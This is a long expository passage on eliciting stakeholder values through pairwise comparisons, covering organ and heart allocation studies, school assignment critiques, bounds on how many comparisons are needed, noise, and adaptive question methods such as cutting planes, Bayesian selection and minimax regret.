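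Anagnostides and colleagues also say that comparing every pair would be too demanding because so many features matter in organ allocation. The network avoided this problem, which would arise with a long list, by keeping its lists to between six and eight criteria. People spent eight minutes on the lung exercise, so they may instead have answered too quickly to think through the trade-offs.

Their most fundamental objection is again that weights on criteria are only a means to an end. Few people care about distance for its own sake. They care about wasted organs, cost and delay, and a computer can estimate how the weight on distance affects these. The history of the lung score strongly supports this objection.

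The case for asking only about results is weaker for criteria that people value in themselves. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that, for a fixed pool of patients, priority for prior living donors should have a weight of zero, although a positive weight might encourage donation. But one participant in a kidney study called the prior donor "most deserving of all on the waiting list". This claim about what society owes a person doesn't depend on the policy's total benefits. Whether such claims should count is an ethical question, and asking only about results assumes that they shouldn't.

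The network's earlier documents contain a partial answer to the means-and-ends objection. The weights are advisory and simulations are run afterwards, so the committee can reject weights that lead to bad results. But the committee decides which results are bad, and the people who took part in the exercise have no say in that decision.

### The results of two policies

Zilberstein and colleagues put the results themselves on the screen. With advice from clinical experts, they chose six objectives for heart allocation. A sample question from their interface shows how the objectives look to a participant, and the last column gives the average weights the researchers eventually fitted:

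| Objective | Option A | Option B | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
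| Miles traveled per donor heart | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

The screen translates rates into numbers of people. Option B means 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged communities. Participants can choose A, choose B or say that the two are too close to call. The options are hypothetical and need not be achievable under any existing policy.

The 26 respondents came from academic communities where the researchers shared the survey. An algorithm chose each question based on earlier answers and stopped once it had narrowed down the weights enough. This took an average of 39.8 comparisons per person (range 17 to 74). Each person then answered ten more random questions as a test. The fitted linear utilities correctly predicted 75.8% of those answers, or 80.0% after the researchers excluded the 12 "too close to call" answers. A linear model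 almost never gives two options exactly the same score, so it gets nearly every tie wrong.

Many of the remaining errors involved options that the model scored as similar. When the researchers also counted predictions as correct if the participant's choice scored at most 0.1 below the alternative, accuracy rose to 91.2% with ties included.

The researchers also tested whether a linear formula was too simple. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing, and a language model might pick up exceptions or thresholds that fixed weights cannot express. They used three language models to predict the test answers in three ways: from a person's answers and explanations alone, with the fitted weights added, and with the linear model handling every clear-cut case. The linear model alone got 82.3% right, while the best of the nine combinations got 79.2%. Without the weights, the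 language models got 65% to 73%.

The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four of the 130 test answers. Two of the three language models were also small, and the algorithm had chosen its questions to estimate linear weights. The result is decent evidence that a linear utility was adequate for these people and that their explanations added little, but language models might do better with other questions.

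Asking about results produced very different weights from asking about criteria. In the network's heart exercise, "good post-transplant outcomes" received about 6% of the weight, whereas life-years gained received 37% in this study. The two studies had different participants, and the terms also have different meanings. Life-years gained means extra life compared with staying on the waiting list, so it also favors giving hearts to people who would soon die without one. Even so, the difference is a reason not to treat either set of weights as the definitive value that people place on survival.

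### From the weights to a policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts using the average weights. They used records from January to March 2019 for training and simulated the rest of the year. As a benchmark, they computed the best allocation possible with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients. The network achieved 95% of the benchmark's utility, while the current US rules achieved 66%.

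In the simulation, the trained policy more than doubled the life-years gained per donor, from 4.53 to 10.10. It also raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 58.8% to 66.2%. The average distance hearts traveled rose from 610 to 731 miles.

Most of the improvement did not depend on asking anyone about their values. A simple policy that always gives the heart to the patient with the most predicted life-years to gain scored 92%. A better allocation method and the other five objectives together raised the score to 95%. This gain included a rise in the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients from 60.8% to 66.2%, which some stakeholders may consider well worth having. The simulation relies on historical records, in which hospitals were responding to the old rules, so it cannot show how they would adapt to new ones. The same researchers stress this problem in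 their other paper.

A sample of 26 academics cannot show what patients, donor families, transplant staff or the public want. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large US heart transplant centers, but that doesn't make the respondents representative of them. The sample is also too small to reveal reliable differences between groups. The researchers removed people who quit, typically after about eight questions, so the sample may exclude those who found the task confusing or objectionable.

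The 95% is therefore a score against these respondents' average values, which the current rules were never designed to satisfy. The study does show that some people can compare policy results consistently enough to fit a useful model. A more direct test would be to show patients and clinicians the predicted results of the trained policy and the current rules side by side, without labels, and ask which they prefer.

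### How far this answers the objection to fixed menus

Besides the missing options described earlier, Robertson and Salehi object to three assumptions behind many preference-based systems: that people have fixed preferences over the options, that those preferences reflect all their relevant values and needs, and that combining preferences shows what is best for the group. Asking stakeholders to compare policy results addresses some of these objections.

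Comparing the results of whole policies helps most when stakeholders care about effects on the group. In San Francisco, schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice. Families can't object to segregation by ranking schools, because no single family's choice causes it. If they compared the results of whole assignment policies, those results could include segregation, travel time and the share of children who get their first choice. Parents could then support mixed schools and still put the same popular school first for their own child.

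San Francisco's officials have already used results in a similar way. In 2014 Matt Kasman showed them simulations of a proposal to give local students priority over students from underserved neighborhoods. They rejected it because the simulations predicted that it would hinder equal access to education. Robertson and Salehi want families to be able to use such tools too, though they say this needs much more work.

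Results still have to be combined across people who disagree. In the heart study, the weight on access for patients who are hard to match averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about it far more than the rest. Averaging the weights is one way to settle the disagreement, but it gives those few people no chance to persuade the others.

When stakeholders compare results instead of options, the list of results can still leave out values that matter to them. Participants in the heart study were not limited to existing policies, which is an advantage over ranking existing schools, but they could consider only six objectives. Those six omitted priority for children and for prior living donors, which came second and third in the network's heart exercise. Fixed weights also cannot express a minimum, such as a transplant rate for disadvantaged patients below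 which no policy is acceptable.

Comparing results does least to address the assumption that preferences are fixed. Parents in San Francisco built their rankings from school tours, scattered websites and advice from other parents, and the rankings took on the biases of their social circles. Many then defended their list as the best reflection of their child's interests, although they had struggled to make it. Most people have even less experience judging a 14-point difference in waiting-list survival than choosing a school, so they probably form many of their views during the exercise. The heart study's algorithm discards weights that conflict with earlier answers, so if a participant changes their mind halfway through, it may already have discarded the weights that fit their new view.

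The deliberation that Robertson and Salehi propose for schools would also suit transplant policy. Patients, donor families and clinicians could argue about the list of results and hear each other's reasons before comparing anything. In the heart study, that list came from researchers and clinical experts, and in the network's exercises, its committees chose the criteria.

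## How many comparisons does a model of one person need?

The heart study gave each person about 40 comparisons, and the food-donation study began with 40 to 50. Whether that is enough depends partly on how many models the answers must distinguish. A yes/no answer can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k models, however the questions are chosen.

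### Ranking a list

Suppose a researcher wants a volunteer's complete ranking of 15 charities and knows only the charities' names. With n = 15, there are n(n − 1)/2 = 105 pairs. If the volunteer's answers are consistent, the researcher can skip many pairs, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Standard sorting methods use this fact and need about n log₂ n comparisons, or 59.

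Fully ranking 15 charities by pairwise comparison takes at least 41 answers in the worst case. The charities can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, and 40 answers can distinguish at most 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, of them. In *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, Stober and Weiß (2022) list the true worst-case minimum as 42, which researchers established by exhaustive computer search.

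For n = 15 charities, 14 comparisons (n − 1) are enough to find the volunteer's favorite, because each comparison eliminates one charity. Fourteen is also the smallest number that can link all the charities, directly or through others. Without these links, the charities form separate groups, and the answers give no information about how the utilities in one group compare with those in another.

Noisy answers can easily distort estimates based on the minimum number of comparisons. If the 14 comparisons form a chain, the estimated gap between the first charity and the last accumulates the errors of all 14, so its typical error is √14, or about 3.7, times that of a single comparison. If every comparison instead involves the same central charity, any two charities are at most two comparisons apart and the factor is at most √2, or about 1.4. Pukdee and colleagues use the term "connectivity" for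 how closely the comparisons link the items, and prove an upper bound on the error in the estimated utility gaps that falls as connectivity rises.

The numbers grow quickly with the length of the list. The simulation of past food donations included 380 eligible organizations:

| Goal | Comparisons | 15 options | 380 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link all the options | n − 1 | 14 | 379 |
| Rank them all, without noise | at least log₂ n! | 42 | at least 2,714 |
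| Ask about every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 105 | 72,010 |

Even 2,714 answers would produce a ranking for only one donation, because the driving times change with the donor's location.

### What attributes save

Attributes reduce the number of comparisons needed because they rule out most rankings. If none of the 15 charities beats another on both poverty and driving time, the whole ranking for a person with a linear utility depends on a single exchange rate, the number of extra minutes of driving that ten extra points of poverty are worth. Each pair of charities has one switching point, the exchange rate at which the person's preference changes from one to the other. The 105 switching points divide the possible exchange rates into 106 ranges, and everyone within a range ranks the charities identically.

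So only 106 of the 1.3 trillion orders remain. Seven answers can separate 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and they are enough here if the researcher each time asks about the pair whose switching point lies in the middle of those remaining and discards the half that the answer rules out.

Picking questions at random is much less efficient. To be sure of the ranking, the researcher needs answers about the two pairs whose switching points lie just above and just below the volunteer's exchange rate. With random picks, the researcher has to ask 75 of the 105 questions for an even chance of including both.

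*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) proves a general version of this. In its model, each option is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a person prefers the option closer to their ideal point. Linear utilities are a special case. The number of possible rankings of n options grows like n^(2d) instead of n!. On average, identifying the ranking takes a constant multiple of d log n well-chosen comparisons, whereas random selection requires comparing almost all pairs.

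The saving comes from skipping every question whose answer follows from earlier ones. Once k options are ranked, the chance that a comparison with a new option still needs to be asked falls roughly as 1/k², so very few of the comparisons in a long list need to be asked. In simulations with 100 options and no errors, Jamieson and Nowak's method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

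### Learning the weights

A value model usually has to evaluate options that nobody has seen yet, so the researcher needs the weights, not just one ranking. For linear utilities without noise, the researcher needs to ask on the order of d log(1/ε) questions, where d is the number of weights and ε is the acceptable error.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that no method can do better than this. They take about (1/ε)^(d−1) weight vectors, spaced so far apart that no single estimate is within ε of two of them. If two of these vectors led to the same sequence of answers, any algorithm would return the same estimate for both and be wrong about at least one, so there must be at least as many possible answer sequences as vectors.

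Six weights and an error of 0.05 give a rough count for the heart study. The weights add up to 1, so five are free. If each can take about 1/0.05 = 20 distinguishable values, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible models. Identifying one of them takes 5 × log₂ 20 = 21.6 bits, or 22 yes/no answers.

This count ignores constants, which matter at such small numbers. For example, the weights must add up to 100%, so they can't all be large at once. Only 53,130 sets of six weights in steps of five percentage points meet that condition, and 16 answers could separate them. Allowing a third answer, such as "too close to call", also lowers the minimum for the 3.2 million models from 22 to 14. The count therefore gives only a rough scale of dozens of answers rather than hundreds. The heart study's average of about 40 is roughly twice the estimate of 22.

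Without noise, halving the error to 0.025 takes only one more answer for each free weight, or five in total. Formulas with more terms need more answers, because d counts weights and not attributes. By the same rough count, the eight attributes of the food study need 31 answers. Adding a squared term for each attribute raises this to 65, and also adding a weight for every pair of attributes raises it to 186. The food study's more flexible formulas probably ran into this problem.

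### Why some formula is necessary

A utility is monotone if improving an attribute never makes an option worse. Assuming only monotonicity allows too many possible value models. With six attributes scored from 0 to 4, for example, there are 1,751 options whose scores add up to 12, and none is at least as good as another on every attribute. A person could therefore approve of any subset of these options and reject the rest without violating the assumption. That leaves at least 2^1751 possible value models, so learning the right one can take 1,751 yes/no answers.

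Zilberstein and colleagues show that even an easier task, finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two people without having to learn either person's utility function, can require a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of attributes, d. This holds when the utilities can be any monotone functions. The proof uses outcomes that have half of the attributes at the same positive level and the other half at zero. With 20 attributes, there are 184,756 such outcomes. Each person likes some of them, and in the worst case, the number of bits needed to find one that both like is proportional to the number of such outcomes. The proof requires two people because one person could name a favorite.

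This is a worst case in which preferences follow no pattern. Real preferences surely follow some pattern, and a linear utility is one guess at it. The result is a good reason to assume some pattern, but it doesn't show that the linear one is correct.

### Random questions and chosen questions

Even when a person's utility is linear, the choice of questions matters as well as the number of answers. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) treat predicting a person's answers and finding the person's weights as separate problems, and show that random questions can be enough for the first but not the second.

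If the answers contain no noise, random pairs are enough to train a model that predicts a person's future answers. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where ε is now the share of future answers that the model may get wrong and δ is the chance of missing that target. With six weights and ε and δ both set to 0.05, this comes to about 180 answers, again ignoring constants. The guarantee holds for any source of pairs, provided that future questions come from the same source.

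The same answers may contain no information about the weights. Suppose every question sets a poorer, closer charity against a richer, more distant one. Anyone who wants to help poor areas and reduce driving picks the poorer, closer charity, whatever their weights. A researcher could collect a million such answers and predict the next million perfectly without learning whether ten points of poverty are worth one minute of driving or an hour. The model would then be no help to a dispatcher choosing between a poorer, more distant charity and a richer, closer one. Ge and colleagues prove this with two people who have completely different weights but give identical answers to every question, so no estimate based on those answers can be close to both people's weights.

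Their example is extreme. If attributes vary independently, one option is better on everything in half of random pairs with two attributes, but in only 3% with six and under 1% with eight. A milder form of the problem is much more common. As the estimate improves, the researcher can predict the answers to more of the random questions. In the example with 15 charities, once only five of the 105 switching points remain in doubt, only one random question in 21 adds information. Zilberstein and colleagues saw this effect in simulations with six objectives and error-free answers. Random questions failed to reach the target precision within 250 comparisons, while one method of choosing questions reached it in at most about 50.

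A researcher who can choose the pairs can find the weights with a number of questions on the order of d log(√d/ε), according to Ge and colleagues. Their method searches for one weight at a time by repeated halving. The imaginary volunteer from the first section, with weights of 0.8 for poverty and −0.3 for driving and thus a true exchange rate of 26.7 minutes, shows how it works. The researcher assumes only that it lies between 0 and 60, and asks whether a charity with ten more points of poverty is worth a given amount of extra driving:

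| Extra driving | Answer without noise | Range left | Chance of that answer with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | no | 0 to 30 | 52% |
| 15 minutes | yes | 15 to 30 | 59% |
| 22.5 minutes | yes | 22.5 to 30 | 53% |
| 26.25 minutes | yes | 26.25 to 30 | 50% |
| 28.1 minutes | no | 26.25 to 28.1 | 51% |

Five answers narrow the range from 60 minutes to less than two. The method requires options with exactly the right attributes, which are easy to create for imaginary charities but, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, harder to create with text for a language model.

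### The arithmetic of noise

This search is unreliable when answers are noisy, as the last column of the table shows. If the volunteer has the Bradley–Terry noise described in the first section, the chance of getting all five answers right is 4%, compared with 3% from tossing a coin. The questions that work well for a perfectly consistent person are close calls, which real people answer almost at random.

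One remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. Under the ideal assumption that every answer is independent, the number of repetitions needed to tell a tendency p from an even split at 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

Ruling out an even split takes about 12 answers for a 75/25 tendency, about 92 for a 60/40 tendency, and about 1,500 for the choice between charities C and B in the first section, at 52.5%. These figures are optimistic. With 92 answers, a result of exactly 60% is just enough to rule out an even split, but a person with a true tendency of 60% will fall below that about half the time. To detect the tendency four times out of five, the researcher needs about 194 answers if it is 60/40, or 29 if it is 75/25.

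In the method of Ge and colleagues, the search for a weight stops when a person's repeated answers show no clear majority. A near-even split means that the person is almost indifferent, so the trade-off in the question is already close to their own exchange rate.

Larger trade-offs also reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the volunteer's exchange rate is above 20 minutes of driving per ten points of poverty. If the question compares ten points with 20 minutes, the utility gap is 0.2 and detecting the preference takes about 380 answers. Comparing thirty points with an hour tests the same rate, but the gap is 0.6 and detection takes about 41 answers. This assumes that the volunteer's errors don't grow with the size of the differences.

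Ge and colleagues point out that under Bradley–Terry noise, even the otherwise useless questions, where one option is better on both attributes, can be informative, because how often a person picks the better option reveals the size of the utility gap. If a volunteer picks the better charity 89% of the time, the implied gap of about 2.1 is evidence about the weights. Relying on this with real people would be unwise, because every slip of attention would count in the fit as evidence about the person's values.

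The weakest assumption in these calculations is that repeated answers are independent. Jamieson and Nowak show that, under this assumption, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q)², where q is the chance of a wrong answer. That factor is 4 for an error rate of 25% and 25 for one of 40%. But they note that a single person may well give the same wrong answer every time. Repeating a question then increases confidence in the answer without making it more accurate, and even an unlimited number of questions can't guarantee the exact ranking.

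Their alternative is to ask related questions. To check whether a person prefers A to B, the researcher picks other options that probably rank between them and asks how each compares with A and with B. They tried this on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. With the sounds placed in two dimensions, the method used 14.5% of the possible comparisons, or roughly 700 for each ranking, and 31% of the pairs in the resulting rankings disagreed with the human judgments. The placement itself, which drew on all the data, disagreed with 23%, so the method came fairly close to the best that two dimensions allowed. But 700 questions are far more than most stakeholders would answer.

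### Fifty answers or five hundred?

A fitted model doesn't need a reliable majority on any single pair, because every answer contributes to the same few weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the maximum-likelihood fit under Bradley–Terry noise. With high probability, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

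√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of answers and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Because of the square root, halving the error takes about four times as many random questions. Without noise, a researcher who chose the questions would need only one more answer per free weight.

A rough calculation shows what this means for one person. Suppose there are eight independent attributes, scaled so that the differences within random pairs have a standard deviation of 1, and that each has a true weight of 0.5. Standard formulas for the uncertainty of the fit give approximately:

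| Random questions | Typical error in each weight | 95% range for a weight of 0.5 | Random pairs the model orders correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 91% |
| 800 | 0.09 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 95% |

With 50 answers, the researcher can't be confident that a given attribute counts in an option's favor. The model still picks the option with the higher true utility in about five out of six random pairs, because errors in different weights partly cancel and many pairs aren't close. A model fitted to 50 random questions can therefore be accurate enough to predict choices but far too imprecise to show what someone values. The formulas are only approximate for so few answers, and the real errors are probably larger. Few people will answer 800 questions, so greater precision has to come from better questions or, if the aim is to describe a group, from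 pooling answers across people.

More answers also don't help with attributes that barely differ between the options in each pair. Zhu and colleagues measure error only in the directions that the compared pairs cover, so their limit doesn't apply to the separate weights of poverty and income if the two always move together. If almost no question compares organizations of different sizes, a few stray answers could give size a large weight, and the model might then rank the largest organization first every time. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of answers, there are cases in which acting on the best-fitting weights leads to a substantial loss. They propose a pessimistic rule that scores each option near the bottom of the range consistent with the answers, so that poorly covered options don't win by accident.

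The accuracy of reward models for language models also depends on which pairs people compare. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose questions, with another AI model supplying the correct answers. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%. The two datasets that concentrated on safety had the lowest connectivity to the test questions, and models trained on them were the least accurate. Training on the dataset with the highest connectivity gave only 78% accuracy. The best result, 82%, came from a dataset with fairly high connectivity and larger utility gaps.

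## How many comparisons can a good choice of questions save?

Adaptive elicitation means choosing each question based on the answers so far. In simulations, it has saved from about a tenth to more than four-fifths of the comparisons, depending mostly on what the researcher wants to learn and which method it is compared with. In a field test, 193 people each answered ten chosen questions and ten random ones, and more of them preferred the recommendation based on the chosen questions. The advantage shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when people change their minds or decide in a way the model can't represent.

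### One unknown weight

Suppose only poverty and driving time matter to the food volunteer from the first section, and we score each from 0 to 1. 60% poverty scores 1 on the first attribute. A charity next door scores 1 on the second, and one an hour's drive away scores 0. The two weights add up to 1, so the weight on poverty, w, fully describes the volunteer's preferences. This volunteer's w is 0.73, but the researcher knows only that it is between 0 and 1.

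Any comparison between a poorer charity and a closer one tests whether w is above some threshold. If the poorer charity leads by a on poverty and the other leads by b on closeness, the volunteer picks the poorer one when wa > (1 − w)b, or w > b/(a + b). For example, charity A (40% poverty, 30-minute drive) leads charity B (20% poverty, 10-minute drive) by a third on poverty and trails it by a third on closeness, so choosing between them tests whether w is above 0.5.

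The halving search from the previous section puts each threshold in the middle of the remaining range, so five answers narrow the range to a width of 1/32, or about 0.03. If the thresholds instead fall at random between 0 and 1, the average width after k answers is 2/(k + 2), so it takes 62 questions to reach an average of 1/32.

One wrong answer can leave the true weight outside the final range. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the volunteer has a 27% chance of picking B over A. If this happens on the first question, the researcher keeps the range from 0 to 0.5 and discards the half that contains the true weight, 0.73. The volunteer then answers the next four questions correctly, each time indicating a weight above the threshold, and the range ends at 0.47 to 0.50. This range is as narrow as it would be if every answer had been right. The only sign of a mistake is that the last four answers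 all pointed toward 0.5, which would happen one time in 16 without any mistake.

### Cutting planes

Cutting-plane methods extend the halving idea to several weights. Six weights that add up to 1 form a five-dimensional shape, and each comparison draws a flat boundary through it. Zilberstein and colleagues used a version with four steps for their heart study:

1. Keep every set of weights that agrees with the answers so far.
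2. Find a point well inside the remaining shape, away from all its boundaries. Before any answers, this point gives each of the six objectives a weight of 1/6.
3. Invent two options that are equally good under those weights and that differ in the direction where the shape is most stretched out.
4. Ask for a choice, discard the weights on the wrong side of the boundary, and repeat until the shape is small enough.

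Earlier versions could waste questions on nearly parallel cuts, which leave a shape that is thin in one direction and still wide in the others. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) avoid this by planning a batch of cuts at right angles to one another. They prove that the shape's diameter shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with every batch, but in their experiments the method was about as fast as the standard one.

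The basic cutting-plane method assumes that people make no errors. Zilberstein and colleagues move each boundary outward by a margin so that a small mistake doesn't exclude the true weights, but this makes the estimate less precise. To keep 0.73 in the range after the mistake in the one-weight example, the researcher would have to move every boundary outward by 0.23, and consistent answers could then never make the range narrower than 0.46. Wei and colleagues also describe a variant that allows for a limited number of wrong answers, which suits occasional mistakes better than a margin does.

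In the error-free simulations mentioned earlier, the cutting-plane method needed at most about 50 questions, while random questions missed the target even after 250. Zilberstein and colleagues tried each method on 20 random sets of weights at every level of precision. They also tested iterative sieving, which starts with a long list of candidate weights, has the person rank a small random sample, and uses that ranking to eliminate every candidate that can no longer be the best. Iterative sieving comes with a guarantee on the expected number of questions, but it needed more than 100 at the higher levels of precision.

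The researchers then combined the two methods. In the heart study, they used cutting planes to choose up to 30 questions, then switched to sieving if the answers had not yet determined the weights. In simulation, this hybrid needed fewer questions than either method alone and about as many as the fastest competing method, the attribute-by-attribute halving search of Ge and colleagues.

Random questions can still be useful, because the target was a limit on the error in the weights, and a model can predict most of a person's choices without meeting that target.

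With noisy answers, the halving search lost the most accuracy, and the hybrid's error was 30% lower. But even for the hybrid and cutting planes, the error rose to as much as 0.35 at the highest noise level, against a target of 0.05. A method that stops at a precision of 0.05 has reached it only if the answers were consistent, which also applies to the results for the 26 people in the heart study. The simulated noise was mild, because it could flip an answer only when the two utilities were within 0.1 of each other, whereas a person who clicks the wrong button can make a mistake of any size.

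### Expected information gain

Bayesian methods assign a probability to each set of weights, then raise it when an answer agrees with those weights and lower it when an answer disagrees. No set is ever discarded. The next question is the one expected to reduce the uncertainty most.

In the one-weight case, suppose the researcher assumes that every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The most informative threshold is then the one with half the probability on either side. The table compares this with simple halving when the volunteer, whose true weight is 0.73, gets the first question wrong and the next four right:

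| Question | Halving: threshold | Halving: range left | Bayesian: threshold | Bayesian: probability that w is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong answer) | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.28 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.47 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.57 | 92% |

By the fifth question, the Bayesian method is testing a threshold in the half that simple halving ruled out. After two more correct answers, it puts 72% of the probability between 0.66 and 0.76. It is slower than simple halving when every answer is correct, and it depends on a realistic error rate. If the researcher assumes an error rate of 10% and the true rate is 30%, the probabilities greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

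A good measure of information also separates two reasons why a researcher can't predict an answer: the researcher may not know the person's weights, or the person may be torn. For example, two questions might each have a 50% chance of either answer. In the first, half of the plausible weights give a 95% chance of A and the other half give a 95% chance of B, so the answer provides 0.71 bits of information about the weights. In the second, all the plausible weights give a 50% chance of each answer, so the answer provides no information about them.

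*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) uses a shortcut that misses this distinction. It scores a question by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that A wins, so both questions above score 0.25. The method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which each round pairs players with similar results. It gives each item its own score and does not estimate weights for attributes.

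In a simulation with 100 items and no human participants, the Swiss method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better, so the saving was about 86%. One hundred items form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 comparisons cover each pair more than three times on average, and the simulation counts every repeat as new evidence. Researchers using the Swiss method must also wait for the results of one round before setting the next, while they can send random pairs to annotators all at once.

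Results from real language-model training are less encouraging. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own responses, with AI judges picking the better one. Choosing the pairs by an uncertainty rule gave little or no improvement over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The rule helped most clearly with one small model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that a different selection pipeline makes preference data more efficient, so the problem may be specific to the rule that Oh and colleagues tested. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to another possible reason for the mixed results. Formulas for how much information a comparison provides often rely on a local approximation to the reward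 model, and researchers have not fully studied how good that approximation is for neural networks.

We can infer little about a panel of stakeholders from these findings. An AI judge can label another thousand pairs cheaply, so extra computing time is a serious drawback by comparison. A transplant surgeon will answer perhaps 40 questions, so a few seconds of computing between questions hardly matters.

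The question that is most informative in theory may also be a poor one to ask people. According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), the usual noise formula favors pairs whose options are far apart, but people are most confident when the options are a moderate distance apart. If the options differ too much, such as a charity in a very poor area an hour away and one in a rich area next door, people may have no common ground for comparing them. The previous section's case for larger trade-offs assumed that errors don't grow with the size of the differences, so designers should use that technique in moderation.

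### Minimax regret

Someone allocating food can choose among the three charities after one answer, without knowing w to two decimal places. If the volunteer picks charity A over charity B, w is above 0.5, and A is at least as good as B at every remaining weight. Charity C has the same poverty rate as A and a longer drive, so it can never beat A. Four more answers would make the estimate of w more precise without changing the choice.

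Minimax regret generalizes this. For each option, the researcher calculates the largest utility loss, relative to the best option, under any weights still possible. The method recommends the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Suppose earlier answers have left w between 0.45 and 0.70. Choosing A could then lose at most 0.03, if w is 0.45, while choosing B could lose as much as 0.13. If a loss of 0.03 is tolerable, the researcher can stop asking questions and recommend A.

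The saving applies only to the options on the list. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that a small regret for one set of options doesn't carry over to another, which is why they estimated the weights instead. A dispatcher who faces new charities and distances with every donation has the same problem, but a hospital choosing once among five policies doesn't.

In plain minimax regret, as in cutting-plane methods, a wrong answer can exclude the true weights. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents a version that tolerates some inconsistency. It either minimizes the worst-case regret or maximizes the worst-case utility of the recommendation. To choose a question by worst-case utility, the method calculates the highest utility it could guarantee after each possible answer, then picks the question with the highest guarantee after its least helpful answer.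 The method limits the total amount by which a person's answers may conflict with the weights. One answer can account for much of that total, so the method tolerates a single large mistake better than one that allows an equal margin on every answer.

### The COVID-19 field test

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston and colleagues tested the worst-case utility version on MTurk workers. They generated 25 policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get a critical care bed, and simulated their results using British data from the spring and summer of 2020. Participants compared policies by life-years saved, overall survival, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

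Each participant answered ten questions that the algorithm chose and ten random ones. Half started with the random questions, and three short puzzles separated the two sets. The researchers then worked out a recommended policy from each set of answers and asked the participant to choose between the two policies without saying which was which.

Of the 193 participants who passed the attention checks, 155 had a preference in that final question. By the study's figures, 94 of them chose the recommendation from the adaptive questions and 61 chose the one from the random questions. The study's reported gain of 21% is the difference of 33 people as a share of the 155. It does not mean that the recommended policies were 21% better. It also does not show how many questions the adaptive method saves, because both methods used ten.

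The method could also guarantee a higher utility after adaptive questions (0.60) than after random ones (0.52). This is weaker evidence, because the algorithm chooses its questions to raise that number and the guarantee depends on the utility model being right. The final choice is more convincing because the participants judged the results themselves. Still, 61 people preferred the policy from random questions, so the adaptive method is far from reliable for any one person.

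Choosing the best next question takes time, and a delay could have biased the test by showing participants which questions came from the algorithm. The researchers therefore calculated the next question in advance for every possible sequence of one to nine answers. With three possible answers to each question, there were 29,523 such sequences.

### Fixed designs and stopping rules

A researcher can also save comparisons without adapting the questions to the answers. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, list several such designs for the ratio judgments of the analytic hierarchy process. In the Best–Worst Method, a person names the best and the worst option, then compares the best with all the others and all the others with the worst. This takes 2n − 3 comparisons for n options, so 15 options need 27 comparisons instead of the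 105 needed to compare every pair. A spanning tree uses the 14 comparisons needed to link all 15 options. Filling patterns lie in between, and spread the comparisons evenly so that a chain of only a few comparisons links any two options.

Fixed designs differ in how well they reveal mistakes. The estimates from a spanning tree reproduce every answer exactly, including the wrong ones, so the data can't reveal an error. In the Best–Worst Method, the comparisons of a middling option with the best and with the worst should together agree with the direct comparison of best and worst, which gives the researcher a check. In a tree or a filling pattern, the questions don't depend on earlier answers, so an early mistake can't misdirect later questions, and the designer can print the questions on paper or shuffle their order. The main drawback is that some questions are wasted on options that have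 no chance of winning.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek propose a method, ALEC, to avoid this waste when only the best option matters. It starts with enough comparisons to link all the options. After each answer, it updates the ranking and asks the person to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. It stops when the estimated probability that the leader's score is more than 5% below that of the true best option falls to 10% or less. If this never happens, it stops after 2n additional comparisons.

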